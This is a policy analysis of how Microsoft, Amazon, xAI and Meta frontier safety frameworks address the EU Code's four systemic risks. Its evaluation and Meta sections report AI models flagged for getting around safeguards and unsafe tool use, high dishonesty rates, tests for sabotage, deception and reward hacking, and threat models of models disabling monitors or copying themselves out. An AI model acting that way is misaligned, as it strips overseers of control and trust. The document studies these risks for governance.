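Measure 4.1 of the Code requires measurable tiers for each of the four named risks, and the published framework of February 2026 does not meet this requirement for two of them. The levels for the older capabilities might not all satisfy the measure either. Microsoft describes its thresholds as qualitative and values their flexibility. Several depend on whether a model provides "meaningful uplift", which the appendix does not quantify. A controlled trial could measure uplift by comparing people with and without the model, but someone would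 still have to decide how large a difference is meaningful.

This doesn't prove that Microsoft has breached its commitments, because the AI Office receives a fuller version of the framework, which might contain provisional tiers. That seems unlikely for February 2026, because Microsoft wrote that it was still researching its criteria, and it would have had no reason to write that if it had removed finished tiers to protect secrets. Microsoft also promises to publish material revisions within 30 days of adopting them. The first levels for two of its five risks would surely count as material, so the public should find out if Microsoft adopts any.

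Timing is a better defence, because the new version came out during the AI Office's first-year grace period. A company that openly lists a risk and says its work is unfinished has a fair claim to good faith. This defence became weaker after August 2026.

It is also unclear whether Microsoft had a model that the duty applied to. Both passages refer to models that Microsoft develops itself, and the framework doesn't name any that the EU classes as posing systemic risk. If Microsoft had no such model in early 2026, it added the two risks before the Code required it to.

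### Amazon's three risks

Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* for the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It sets a single "Critical Capability Threshold" for each of three risks:

- **CBRN weapons:** the model gives expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. The help must go materially beyond what people can get from other public tools and research.
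- **Offensive cyber operations:** the model gives a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, enough extra help to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.
- **Automated AI research and development:** the model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development and deployment of advanced models that pose severe risks.

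Amazon says it will not release a model that reaches a threshold until it has suitable safeguards in place.

Amazon's third threshold, on automated research, overlaps less with loss of control than its title suggests. Its examples of severe risks are faster development of CBRN weapons and of hacking methods, which are the other two risks on Amazon's list. A model that resisted being shut down but couldn't run a research programme would not reach the threshold. Amazon's framework therefore lacks two of the Code's four risks, although on a generous reading it might partly cover loss of control.

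Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year and update it as necessary, so a review was due by February 2026. Web searches found no later version and no separate Amazon framework for the EU, though either could exist.

### The tests of Nova Premier

Amazon has published the results of applying its framework to two models, and these show more of its priorities. The first was Nova Premier, then its most capable model. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) appeared a few days before the final Code. Amazon employees wrote the paper, but two outside organisations reviewed parts of the work, Nemesys Insights for CBRN and METR for AI research.

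For CBRN, the team ran benchmarks on hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry and on correcting errors in laboratory procedures. Nemesys then asked the model 120 questions on biological topics, and three experts scored each answer without knowing each other's scores. The model refused 20 questions, partly deflected 22 and directly answered 78, including 44 that the experts had said it definitely should not answer.

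The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely displayed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's threshold for biological weapons. The study was limited, and Amazon said later rounds would be more rigorous.

Nova Premier scored higher than its predecessor, Nova Pro, on cybersecurity knowledge but solved about the same share of 40 practical hacking challenges. Amazon's security staff also tried to get it to write malware that evades detection and find unknown flaws in open-source software. They concluded that it stayed within the cyberattack threshold.

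In at least one challenge, a content filter stopped the model before it could produce working attack code. Amazon says in its framework that it tests the outer limits of a model's abilities and then checks the safeguards separately. A result obtained with filters on is better evidence about the safeguards than about the limits of the model's abilities.

Of Nova Premier's tests, those of AI research come closest to covering loss of control. The model first attempted programming tasks from RE-Bench, a set of realistic machine-learning problems. One task was to repair a model with a deliberately corrupted vocabulary layer. Nova Premier worked out much of the damaged model's structure by reading error messages, but submitted a repair that crashed. METR checked six tasks and found that every solution either didn't work or was much worse than the reference solution.

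Amazon then ran 100 simulations. In each one, an AI agent invented a scenario, and several copies of the model worked together or competed on a complex task. Other models scored the copies for behaviour such as unsafe tool use or attempts to get around safeguards. They flagged 56% of the scenarios with Nova Premier, compared with 33% with Nova Pro. Krishna and colleagues attribute the increase to the newer model's ability to handle more complex interactions, and report that none of the behaviour crossed a threshold.

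That last finding offers limited reassurance because the relevant threshold was the full automation of dangerous research. An agent could get around its safeguards in every round without reaching that threshold. A threshold for loss of control would have given Amazon a reason to decide how many such incidents were too many.

METR also looked for early signs of sabotage, strategic deception and reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task as intended) and observed none. Amazon's filters were running during these trials and might have hidden what the model could do, so METR recommended repeating some of the trials with the filters off.

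So Amazon had examined some behaviour relevant to loss of control before it signed the Code. It classified the work under AI research and had no separate standard for judging the results.

### The tests of Nova 2.0 Lite

Krishna, Memelli and colleagues published the second evaluation, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, in January 2026, after Amazon had signed the Code. They used the 2025 framework and the same three risks, and described the new model as one of the most capable reasoning models in its series.

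Its scores on the biology and chemistry benchmarks were close to Nova Premier's. The figures below are shares of the maximum score:

| Benchmark | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge, biology | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Hazardous knowledge, chemistry | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Correcting laboratory procedures (multiple choice) | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Correcting laboratory procedures (written answers) | 0.23 | 0.24 |
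| Solving problems in virology experiments | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Both models outscored expert virologists on the last of these tests, where the experts average 0.22 even with internet access. Amazon still placed Nova 2.0 Lite below its threshold, which concerns whether a non-expert could go on to build and use a weapon.

Nemesys tested that more directly with nearly 800 participants, a much larger test than the previous year's 120 questions. It found the model below the overall CBRN threshold but reported a meaningful improvement in one area, with participants planning a radiological attack doing better on the scientific and technical parts when they had the model's help. Amazon responded with stronger filters and closer monitoring of those topics. METR had left radiological weapons out of its example threshold, but Amazon's result supports testing all four kinds of weapon, as the Code's definition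 implies.

The cyber tests also became more realistic. An AI agent using the model attacked practice networks run by Hack The Box, a company that trains security specialists. It worked alone at first, then with extra context where it had failed, and finally with a person's help. The team found only marginal gains, all in cloud security, and concluded that the model would not help moderately skilled attackers find valuable new flaws.

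Krishna and colleagues include "social engineering", or tricking people into giving away access or information, among the cyber operations they assessed. This is the closest either evaluation comes to covering harmful manipulation, but they give no separate result for social engineering. Even a detailed result would concern deceiving individuals during a cyberattack, which is very different from changing the beliefs of a population.

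For AI research, Nova 2.0 Lite again attempted tasks from RE-Bench. In one task, it eventually found a valid way to speed up a training process. In another, it experimented with a model's design but overlooked training the model. METR relied mainly on transcripts and benchmark scores that Amazon supplied, and agreed that Nova 2.0 Lite had not reached Amazon's threshold.

The 2026 evaluation gives no results from simulations of several agents, although its introduction lists "multi-agent stress tests" among the methods. METR's statement doesn't mention sabotage or deception either. Amazon may have run such tests without publishing them, but its public evidence on loss of control was thinner after it signed the Code than before. The subject was still relevant, since a custom version of Nova 2.0 Lite runs Nova Act, Amazon's service for building agents that operate software by themselves.

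Amazon's testing of CBRN and cyber risks became more thorough between the two evaluations. Amazon had announced plans to improve this testing before the Code was final, so the improvement isn't evidence of the Code's influence.

### Why Amazon's list hasn't grown

Model size could fully explain the difference. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to providers with a model in the systemic-risk class, and the main test for that class is the computing power used in training. Amazon doesn't disclose this figure for Nova Premier, according to the *Amazon Transparency Report* by CRFM, a Stanford University centre that scores AI developers on what they disclose. Amazon's researchers call both Nova models "frontier-scale", but the term has no legal meaning. If neither model is in the class, the Code did not require Amazon to add anything, and its signature on this chapter has had little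 practical effect so far.

The transition periods explain part of the delay. Amazon released Nova Premier in April 2025, so even if it is in the systemic-risk class, the AI Office can't enforce the rules for it until 2027. Nova 2.0 Lite came later and doesn't have that protection, but Amazon published the model's evaluation in January 2026, while the grace period for new models was still running. By late 2026, the transition periods no longer justified a framework with only three risks, at least for a company with a new model in the class.

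Amazon may also have given the AI Office a longer list in confidence. Its public framework predates the Code, and Amazon presents it as fulfilling the commitments made at the Seoul summit, so it may not be the document Amazon uses for the EU. But Amazon's other public statements give no sign of a longer list. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a questionnaire completed in October 2025, Amazon said it focused particularly on CBRN, cyber operations and automated AI research. Asked how it worked with others to reduce risks, "in particular systemic risks", Amazon replied that it took part in industry forums, supported academic research and worked with independent evaluators, and did not name any further risks.

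The explanation with the most public evidence is that Amazon deals with these subjects outside its framework. It reserves the framework for severe risks that grow with a model's size and ability and need specialised tests. It handles everything else through a wider programme with eight themes, including "controllability". Amazon told Stanford CRFM that its filters block misinformation that undermines public institutions or endangers health. It also puts invisible watermarks in the images and video its models generate, partly to reduce disinformation. It has committed £5 million to an international research project on making AI behave predictably and in line with human values.

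These measures may do some good, but Amazon gave Stanford CRFM no figures on how well its safeguards work. A filter acts on individual requests and replies, and a watermark helps people recognise generated media. Neither shows whether a model has become persuasive enough to shift the views of a population, which is the Code's concern and which a capability tier for manipulation would have to measure.

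In 2025, Microsoft also left most other risks to a wider governance programme. It still forbids manipulative uses of its services under a separate code of conduct, but in 2026 it decided to include manipulation in its framework as well. Amazon could keep its filters and watermarks and also add manipulation to its framework. The Code requires Amazon to add it if one of its new models is in the systemic-risk class, because signatories must set their risk tiers for manipulation and loss of control in the framework itself.

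## xAI: signing the safety chapter alone

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, covered three of the Code's four risks in a draft framework five months before the Code came out. It added the fourth, harmful manipulation, in June 2026, eleven months after announcing that it would sign the safety chapter. In the same version, it removed the only firm numerical limits it had published.

### What xAI accepted and what it rejected

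xAI announced its decision on X on 31 July 2025, two days before the Act's duties for providers took effect. Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI code of practice*, quotes the statement. xAI said that it "supports AI safety" and would sign that chapter, but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions an "over-reach". The statement had no comment on the four risks, so there is no sign that xAI objected to any of them.

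The European Commission disagrees that the Code over-reaches, maintaining in its questions and answers on the final text that the Code helps providers meet their existing duties under the Act and creates no new ones. On that view, xAI must still comply with copyright law, though it has declined one method of doing so.

On transparency and copyright, xAI must prove its compliance without what the European Commission calls "the benefits of facilitating the demonstration of compliance".

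xAI has the same safety commitments under the Code as Microsoft or Amazon. The safety chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, requires "Signatories" in general to identify the four specified risks, and it does not reduce that duty for a company that signed only this chapter. xAI must also set measurable capability tiers for all four risks.

xAI can't easily argue that it had no model covered by these duties, as may have been true of Amazon, because CSET counted Grok 3 in the systemic-risk class. But like other signatories, xAI had the first-year grace period to make its framework comply with the code.

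### The versions of xAI's framework

xAI published two copies of a draft in February 2025 and has replaced it three times since. The table compares the four versions.

| | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN and cyber offence | Yes, under "malicious use" | Yes, under "malicious use" | Yes, under "malicious use" | Yes, as two separate risks |
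| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the Code's words |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No | No | Yes, in name |
| Numerical thresholds | Examples only | Two | The same two | None |
| AI law or code cited | None | None | Californian law | The Code |

### The draft of February 2025

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* of 10 February 2025 divided the dangers into malicious use and loss of control. Malicious use covered CBRN weapons and major cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, with a particular focus on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The draft applied only to future models that xAI had not yet begun to develop.

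For malicious use, xAI proposed six benchmarks and gave an example limit for each. It would treat its safeguards as adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within the limits it eventually chose.

| Benchmark | Example limit | Score given for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Practical virology (VCT) | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists; 35.4% for the best models |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
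| Correcting laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 50% | 79% for human experts |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (BioLP-bench) | 20% | 38.4% for experts |
| Professional hacking challenges (Cybench) | 30% | 35% for the leading model |
| Hazardous cyber knowledge (WMDP-Cyber) | 50% | 55.3% for GPT-4 |

These limits would have been demanding, because existing models already scored above them on four of the six tests. A new Grok could have met those four limits only by performing worse than the existing models or by refusing to answer.

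For loss of control, xAI named deception, power-seeking, "fitness maximization" (an AI's drive to spread copies of systems like itself) and resistance to correction as warning signs. It proposed measuring deception with MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Its example limit was a lying rate below 50%. Other tests would examine whether a model valued power, its own spread, or protection from changes to its values. xAI admitted its plans for this risk were "not yet fully developed".

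The draft did not list manipulation as a risk. It used the word only for users' attempts to manipulate Grok, while the Code is concerned with models manipulating people. xAI promised to explore "truth-seeking" tools that help people assess events, but set no test of whether Grok could mislead the public.

xAI's copy of 20 February kept the same risks and example limits. It did add an exception that let Grok answer dangerous requests if the information was already easy to find, for instance through an internet search.

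### The first framework after the signing announcement

xAI had promised an update within three months but took six. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025 appeared almost three weeks after the signing announcement. It kept the two categories and did not mention the Code, US AI law or manipulation as a risk.

The treatment of malicious use became more specific. xAI identified five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon at which Grok should withhold detailed help:

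- planning an attack;
- getting around controls on supplies and equipment;
- acquiring or producing dangerous materials;
- understanding how to alter traits of a pathogen, such as how easily it spreads;
- carrying out laboratory methods specific to pathogens that infect animals.

Filters would scan conversations for these topics and block the answers. xAI judged the radiological and nuclear risk acceptable, partly because strict controls on nuclear material would stop anyone from acting on Grok's information. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on training Grok to refuse clearly criminal requests, because outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional.

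This version set two firm thresholds for release. xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry and had a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK. The February draft had given the same MASK figure as an example, so xAI was considering it before the Code was final.

Neither threshold is the kind of tier the Code requires. A model can pass the first by refusing questions, however much it knows about weapons, so the test measures a safeguard rather than a capability. The second measures a tendency to lie, which is relevant to loss of control but reveals little about whether a model could evade its operators or stop them from shutting it down. A model might be honest and still be very good at shifting people's political views, so passing MASK would not rule out a risk of manipulation.

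*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical blog post, describes the loss of thresholds as the biggest change from the draft. The post is slightly unfair here, since the February figures were only examples and the August version had two real limits. But xAI had dropped one of the six malicious-use benchmarks and now set no limits for the other five. The figures for these benchmarks were the closest to the Code's capability tiers, so in this respect xAI moved away from the Code just after agreeing to sign the chapter.

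xAI also loosened its rule for releasing models. In February, safeguards counted as adequate only if benchmark scores stayed within the limits. In August, xAI wrote that the safeguards it needed "may depend" on those scores. Both versions allowed for releases whose benefits outweighed the risk shown by a benchmark. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that within about a week, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, well above the company's own limit.

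### The version written for California

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* of 30 December 2025 was the first version to refer to an AI law, and that law was Californian. xAI stated that its framework "complies with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act". According to the law firm Davis Polk, the act requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", which explains the new title.

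xAI also took its definition of catastrophic risk from the act. The earlier focus on more than 100 deaths became one on death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers three kinds of incident:

- expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- a cyberattack or serious crime, such as murder or theft, that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
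- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

Theft by "false pretense" is the closest the definition comes to manipulation, but that is fraud, not an attempt to change what a population believes. xAI could therefore satisfy this definition without adding a risk to its list. xAI kept both numerical thresholds and still did not mention the Code, five months after it agreed to sign the safety chapter.

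### The version that names all four risks

xAI published its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, the newest version found, on 30 June 2026, about a month before the Commission could begin to fine providers. The framework lists CBRN, offensive cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation as xAI's "four primary risk domains".

xAI credits the Code in two footnotes. It describes "Harmful Manipulation Risks" as "terminology used in" the Safety and Security chapter, and says it chose the four domains "following" that chapter. The framework no longer mentions California's act.

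Much of the rest also comes from the Code. xAI describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its process for analysing a risk has the same five parts, in the same order, as the one in Samwald and colleagues' chapter. xAI now promises to proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, and has dropped its earlier exception for releases whose benefits outweigh their risks.

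The new entry on manipulation is very short. xAI defines the risk as the misuse of models with "high manipulative capabilities" in ways that could cause large-scale harm. Unlike the Code, the entry doesn't explain what counts as manipulation or mention high-stakes decision-makers.

Manipulation is the only one of the four risks without a subsection on how xAI addresses it. xAI's existing work on deception and sycophancy (excessive flattery) might make Grok less likely to mislead users without being asked to. That work would do much less to stop a political campaign from using Grok to write tailored messages for millions of voters, which is the kind of misuse xAI's definition of manipulation describes.

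The numerical thresholds are also missing. xAI says it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before accepting a risk, which implies that it has tiers for manipulation. It doesn't publish the tiers or name the benchmarks it uses. The AI Office may have a fuller version. The published document has no changelog, so xAI gives no public reason for removing the two thresholds.

The omission matters most for cyber offence, where xAI's assessment had changed. In December it considered its models less capable than a human professional, but by June it warned that frontier models could give attackers "meaningful uplift" in finding targets, developing exploits and running campaigns. Readers can't tell how close xAI thinks Grok is to its next cyber tier, or what safeguards that tier would require.

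The framework's wording leaves xAI some freedom even where it describes a process. For example, xAI "may utilize" benchmarks for CBRN and applies several safeguards "as appropriate". *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found such language in most frameworks it examined and warned that this can limit outside accountability. That assessment predates the June version of xAI's framework, but the criticism still applies.

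### How much the list had to change

xAI needed to add only one risk, compared with Microsoft's two. CBRN and cyber offence were already in the February 2025 draft under malicious use, and loss of control had its own category. The Code can't have been the reason xAI first included those three. It did lead xAI to redefine loss of control, but xAI's CBRN entry still concerns only malicious use and not the accidents that the Code also covers.

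There is unusually direct evidence that the Code led xAI to add manipulation to its framework's list of risks. The December version, written with California's act in mind, left the list unchanged. The June version added manipulation and cited the Code as the source of the term. Enforcement was also approaching, which may explain why xAI acted then rather than in August 2025. So far, the public framework contains only a name and a one-sentence definition for the new risk.

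## Meta: refusing the Code and choosing risks by its own criteria

Meta has signed none of the Code's chapters, so it has never promised to assess the four risks. It selects the risks in its safety framework using four criteria of its own, which it published five months before the Code. In April 2026 it added loss of control to a list that had covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It did not add harmful manipulation, and manipulation that slowly distorts public opinion would probably not meet its criteria.

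### Meta's case against signing

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, quotes his main objections that the Code creates "legal uncertainties for model developers" and that some of its measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan also feared that it would slow the development of advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that build on them. According to Jackson (2025), in *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*, he was echoing "Stop the Clock", a petition by 40 large businesses for a pause.

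Kaplan doesn't say in his published remarks which measures he meant, but he could have meant many of those in the Code. Its safety chapter sets out detailed methods that Article 55 of the Act doesn't specify, such as hiring outside evaluators, setting measurable tiers, and forecasting when a model will pass the next tier. A company that signs therefore replaces a general duty, which it might meet in several ways, with a detailed promise that is easier to break.

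The complaint about legal uncertainty has some basis too. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance, so a signatory could carry out every measure and still be found to have broken the law. The timing was also tight. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) shows that the guidelines on who must comply, and when, came out on the day Meta refused, about two weeks before the duties took effect.

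While the Code was still a draft, Meta also complained about "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models", as reported in Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is infeasible*. Meta had long released models that anyone could download and modify. The Code requires signatories to monitor how people use a model after release, which is much harder when other people run it on their own computers. This objection applies less to Muse Spark, which Meta launched in April 2026 inside its own assistant, Meta AI.

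None of these objections is about which risks belong on the list. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) notes that the Commission had already said signatories could opt out of individual chapters. Meta could therefore have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did, if it objected only to the copyright rules, or the other two chapters if it objected only to the safety chapter. It did neither, so it either objected to several chapters or didn't want to commit to a code of this kind at all.

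Meta later decided to sign the EU's code on labelling AI-generated content, which suggests that it doesn't object to EU codes in general. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) presents the decision as a continuation of work begun in 2024.

### The Commission's reply

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, replied that companies that don't sign "will have to demonstrate other means of compliance" and "may be exposed to more regulatory scrutiny" (Engadget, *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice*). Signatories could also expect smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

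Regnier described the consequences of refusing but didn't answer Kaplan's argument about scope. The Commission's answer is its general position that the Code adds no duties to those in the Act. The duty to assess systemic risks does come from the Act, but many of the Code's detailed methods don't. Kaplan's objection is therefore stronger against those methods than against the list of risks, especially since Meta's own framework now covers most of that list.

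### Two versions of Meta's framework

In its *Frontier AI Framework* of 3 February 2025, Meta (2025) covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. It mentioned deception and automated AI research only as things that could distort test results or make a model more capable. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* criticised this version for dealing only with misuse by people and ignoring the dangers of AI agents acting with some independence.

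Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version. Its changelog is dated 7 April 2026, and Meta announced it the next day. It adds loss of control and changes much else:

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |
| When a model is "high" risk | It gives significant help towards a threat scenario but doesn't enable one | Its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario |
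| When a model is "critical" risk | It would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk |
| Action at "high" | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Action at "critical" | "Stop development" | "Develop with mitigations" |
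| Review | No fixed interval | At least every twelve months |

A threat scenario is Meta's description of how a catastrophe could happen, such as a small group of people with little training producing a known biological weapon.

The new wording makes it easier for a model to count as dangerous. Under the first version, a model was critical only if the scenario would not happen without it, so a company could argue that a rival's model would have helped an attacker just as much. The Center for AI Policy had complained that the meaning of "uniquely" in that version was unclear. Under the second version, a model only has to be "a material factor" to count as high risk.

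In practice, Meta's response has changed less than the new, much weaker-sounding labels for it suggest. The first version already allowed Meta to release a high-risk model after reducing the risk to moderate, and to resume work on a critical one after finding adequate safeguards. The second version still requires Meta to reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" before it deploys a high-risk model or continues developing a critical one, but it omits the first version's plain statement that Meta would stop.

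Meta has also promised to publish a preparedness report for each frontier model it releases, covering its tests, safeguards and reasons for releasing the model. This report resembles the Model Report that the Code's signatories send to the AI Office.

### Four criteria for choosing risks

Meta includes a risk in its framework only if the outcome meets all four of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** Meta can identify a chain of causes leading to the outcome and define at least one threat scenario along it that testers can simulate.
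- **Catastrophic:** the effects would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody could currently bring about the outcome with existing tools and resources if they had no general-purpose AI. This depends on details such as scale, cost and who is responsible.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the catastrophic effects immediately, or the effects would be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

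These criteria are meant to help Meta decide whether to release a model on the basis of evidence. A test result can't settle that decision if nobody can describe how the model would cause the harm. The criteria also keep attention on the worst outcomes, which a company might neglect if it handled every social effect of AI in one process.

All four criteria were already in the February 2025 version, so Meta didn't invent them to avoid the final Code's list. Meta has since changed the third. The earlier wording compared an outcome with what was possible using "existing tools and resources", which could include AI models already on the market. As those models improved, fewer dangers would have counted as new. The 2026 wording compares the outcome with a world without general-purpose AI, so a danger can still count as new even if current models already pose it.

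### How harmful manipulation fares

Meta's framework doesn't discuss manipulation as a separate risk, but we can work out how its criteria would apply. Suppose a political group uses a model to hold friendly conversations with millions of people over two years. The model gradually persuades many of them that their country's elections are rigged, and they stop accepting the results.

This case could meet the plausibility criterion. The chain of causes is easy to describe, and researchers can test one link by measuring how much a conversation changes people's opinions. They can't easily simulate the effect on a whole country, but Meta requires only that they can simulate some part of the chain.

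The case probably also counts as net new, because a small group could not previously hold a long personal conversation with each of several million people. A propaganda campaign that used AI only to write ordinary posts or leaflets would be less likely to count, since people can already produce those in large numbers.

Meta's general definition of a catastrophic outcome sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss, so people could disagree about what qualifies. Lasting political violence surely would, but a small fall in trust might not, even though it affects millions of people.

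The fourth criterion is the main obstacle. Two years of slow persuasion is not instantaneous, so it would meet the criterion only if Meta considered the damage irremediable, meaning that no feasible remedy exists. But people can change their minds again, journalists can expose the campaign, and platforms can remove the accounts behind it, though these remedies might work badly or come too late. A slow distortion of public opinion would therefore usually fail this criterion, and it might also fail the catastrophic one.

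The best argument against that conclusion is that an influence campaign may go unnoticed. The Code's definition gives particular attention to manipulation that people can't reasonably detect. If a country discovers such a campaign only after a new government has taken control of the courts and the press, the usual remedies may no longer be available. Meta could reasonably include that scenario without changing its criteria.

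Some other forms of manipulation would fit Meta's criteria more easily. The Code's definition also covers manipulating high-stakes decision-makers, and a model that deceived a military commander during a crisis could cause immediate and irreversible harm. The criteria therefore justify leaving out only the slower forms of the Code's fourth risk.

Meta also includes one risk that fits its fourth criterion poorly. Under cybersecurity, it lists large-scale fraud, extortion and scams, in which a model might impersonate people, win victims' trust over time, and run tens of thousands of realistic social media accounts. The harm from these scams builds up one victim at a time, and banks can sometimes recover the money. Many of the same abilities would be useful for political manipulation, but Meta measures the harm from scams in casualties and financial losses, so a campaign that changed people's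 beliefs without taking their money would not count.

### The "other processes" for gradual harms

In the 2026 version, Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms may "unfold gradually or be partially remediable". It says these harms "remain serious" and that it deals with them through "other safety and integrity processes" outside the framework. In the February 2025 version, Meta had said only that the framework did not cover every risk the company assesses.

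Meta doesn't name these processes in that passage, but its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) gives some idea of what they involve. Before launching Muse Spark, the company tested it against long-standing policies on violence, child safety and criminal wrongdoing, and checked its answers for ideological bias. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* also treats content safety and the model's general behaviour as outside the framework.

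A check for ideological bias covers only a small part of manipulation. A model could give balanced answers to ordinary users and still be very persuasive when a political campaign instructs it to argue for one side. To measure that ability, testers would have to ask the model to persuade people and see how well it did.

Leaving manipulation to another process also affects Meta's release decisions. Meta commits to specific safeguards once a model reaches a certain level for the risks in its framework, but for anything else, including manipulation, it says only that final decisions "may also consider additional factors". Amazon takes a similar approach to manipulation, although it has signed the Code and Meta hasn't.

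### How Meta defines loss of control

Meta defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "direct, modify, contain, or shut down" AI systems, with no feasible way to regain it. Three of the four verbs are also in the Code's definition. Requiring that people can't regain control makes Meta's definition narrower, but it helps the risk meet the fourth criterion. Meta assumes that the catastrophe would come "eventually", so the risk qualifies as irremediable even if the harm isn't immediate.

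The company doesn't try to list every disaster that an uncontrolled system might cause, because many may be unforeseeable. It looks instead at two safeguards whose failure could lead to many of them:

- **Evaluation before deployment.** This could fail if AI research speeds up so much that new abilities appear faster than Meta can test for them, or if a model's behaviour in tests stops predicting its behaviour in use.
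- **Monitoring during operation.** This could fail if a model disables the systems that watch it, or learns to behave so that they don't notice anything wrong.

Automated AI research therefore comes under loss of control, as it does in METR's example framework.

Testing has two stages. The first uses fairly simple tasks, such as software work that would take a professional at least two hours. A model that does these consistently moves on to harder tests, which include work typical of a senior research engineer at Meta. Meta also looks at how a model tends to behave. For example, a model at this stage would need to score at least 40% on MASK, the honesty benchmark that xAI used. If that score counts honest answers, Meta's limit is looser than xAI's former one, which required a dishonesty rate below 50%.

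Meta thus published more specific tests for loss of control in April 2026 than Microsoft had two months earlier, although only Microsoft had promised the EU measurable tiers. Meta still uses the category. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, rated the model "moderate or lower" for loss of control.

### Risks marked for research

In section 4.2.4 of the framework, Meta lists dangers that may be catastrophic but that it can't yet test well enough to include. Manipulation is not among them. The list has three entries:

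- **Radiological and nuclear risks.** Meta argues that the main barrier to a nuclear weapon is access to materials, which a model can't provide. It will keep consulting experts about whether and how to test for these risks.
- **Physical autonomy.** A model might direct a swarm of drones to injure people, or cause harm while operating a power grid or water treatment plant.
- **Further forms of loss of control.** People might become so dependent on AI that they can no longer supervise it, or a model might copy itself outside the company's systems and acquire money or computing power.

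Radiological and nuclear risks remain outside Meta's main list, so its framework covers only half of the Code's CBRN category. Meta's argument about materials is more convincing for nuclear weapons than for radiological ones, which don't need weapons-grade material. In Amazon's tests, a model also helped people with parts of the planning for a radiological attack.

The third entry shows that Meta doesn't rule out research on gradual harms. It says the loss of human supervision "can be gradual", as people lose skills and come to rely on AI throughout society. Slow manipulation would also spread through a population without any single moment of disaster. But Meta can argue that false beliefs are easier to correct than lost supervision, which might become impossible to restore.

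Section 5, on future work, doesn't mention manipulation either. Its general research goals are better evaluations, stronger safeguards and better monitoring after release. The current version of the framework has a sample scenario for drone swarms but none for mass persuasion. Meta says it may add risks as its understanding improves, so manipulation could appear in a later version.

### What Meta must still show the AI Office

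If Meta carried out the gap analysis that the Commission suggests, its framework would be useful evidence for the risks of cyber offence and chemical and biological weapons, and for much of the risk of loss of control. Preparedness reports and the framework's provisions on incidents and model security would help Meta show compliance with other duties under Article 55. Meta would need separate evidence on transparency and copyright.

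Of the gaps, Meta would find manipulation the hardest to explain. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole and doesn't require the harm to be immediate or impossible to repair. Meta's fourth criterion may be a sensible way to set priorities within the company, but it wouldn't by itself justify leaving a gradual risk unassessed under the Act.

Meta could reasonably fill this gap by showing that its other processes already assess whether a model can manipulate people on a large scale, and giving the AI Office the results. Or it could argue, with evidence about the particular model, that the risk isn't systemic. Because Meta hasn't signed the Code, it doesn't have to set a measurable tier for manipulation or include the risk in its framework, so the first approach could satisfy the Act even if Meta never changes its published list.

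Meta may also need to assess more models than its framework covers. The framework applies to any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. It also covers models likely to be more capable than existing ones in one of its three risk areas, or at least as capable as a model Meta has already found dangerous. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations that met neither capability condition would fall outside the framework, but the Act would still presume it posed a systemic risk.

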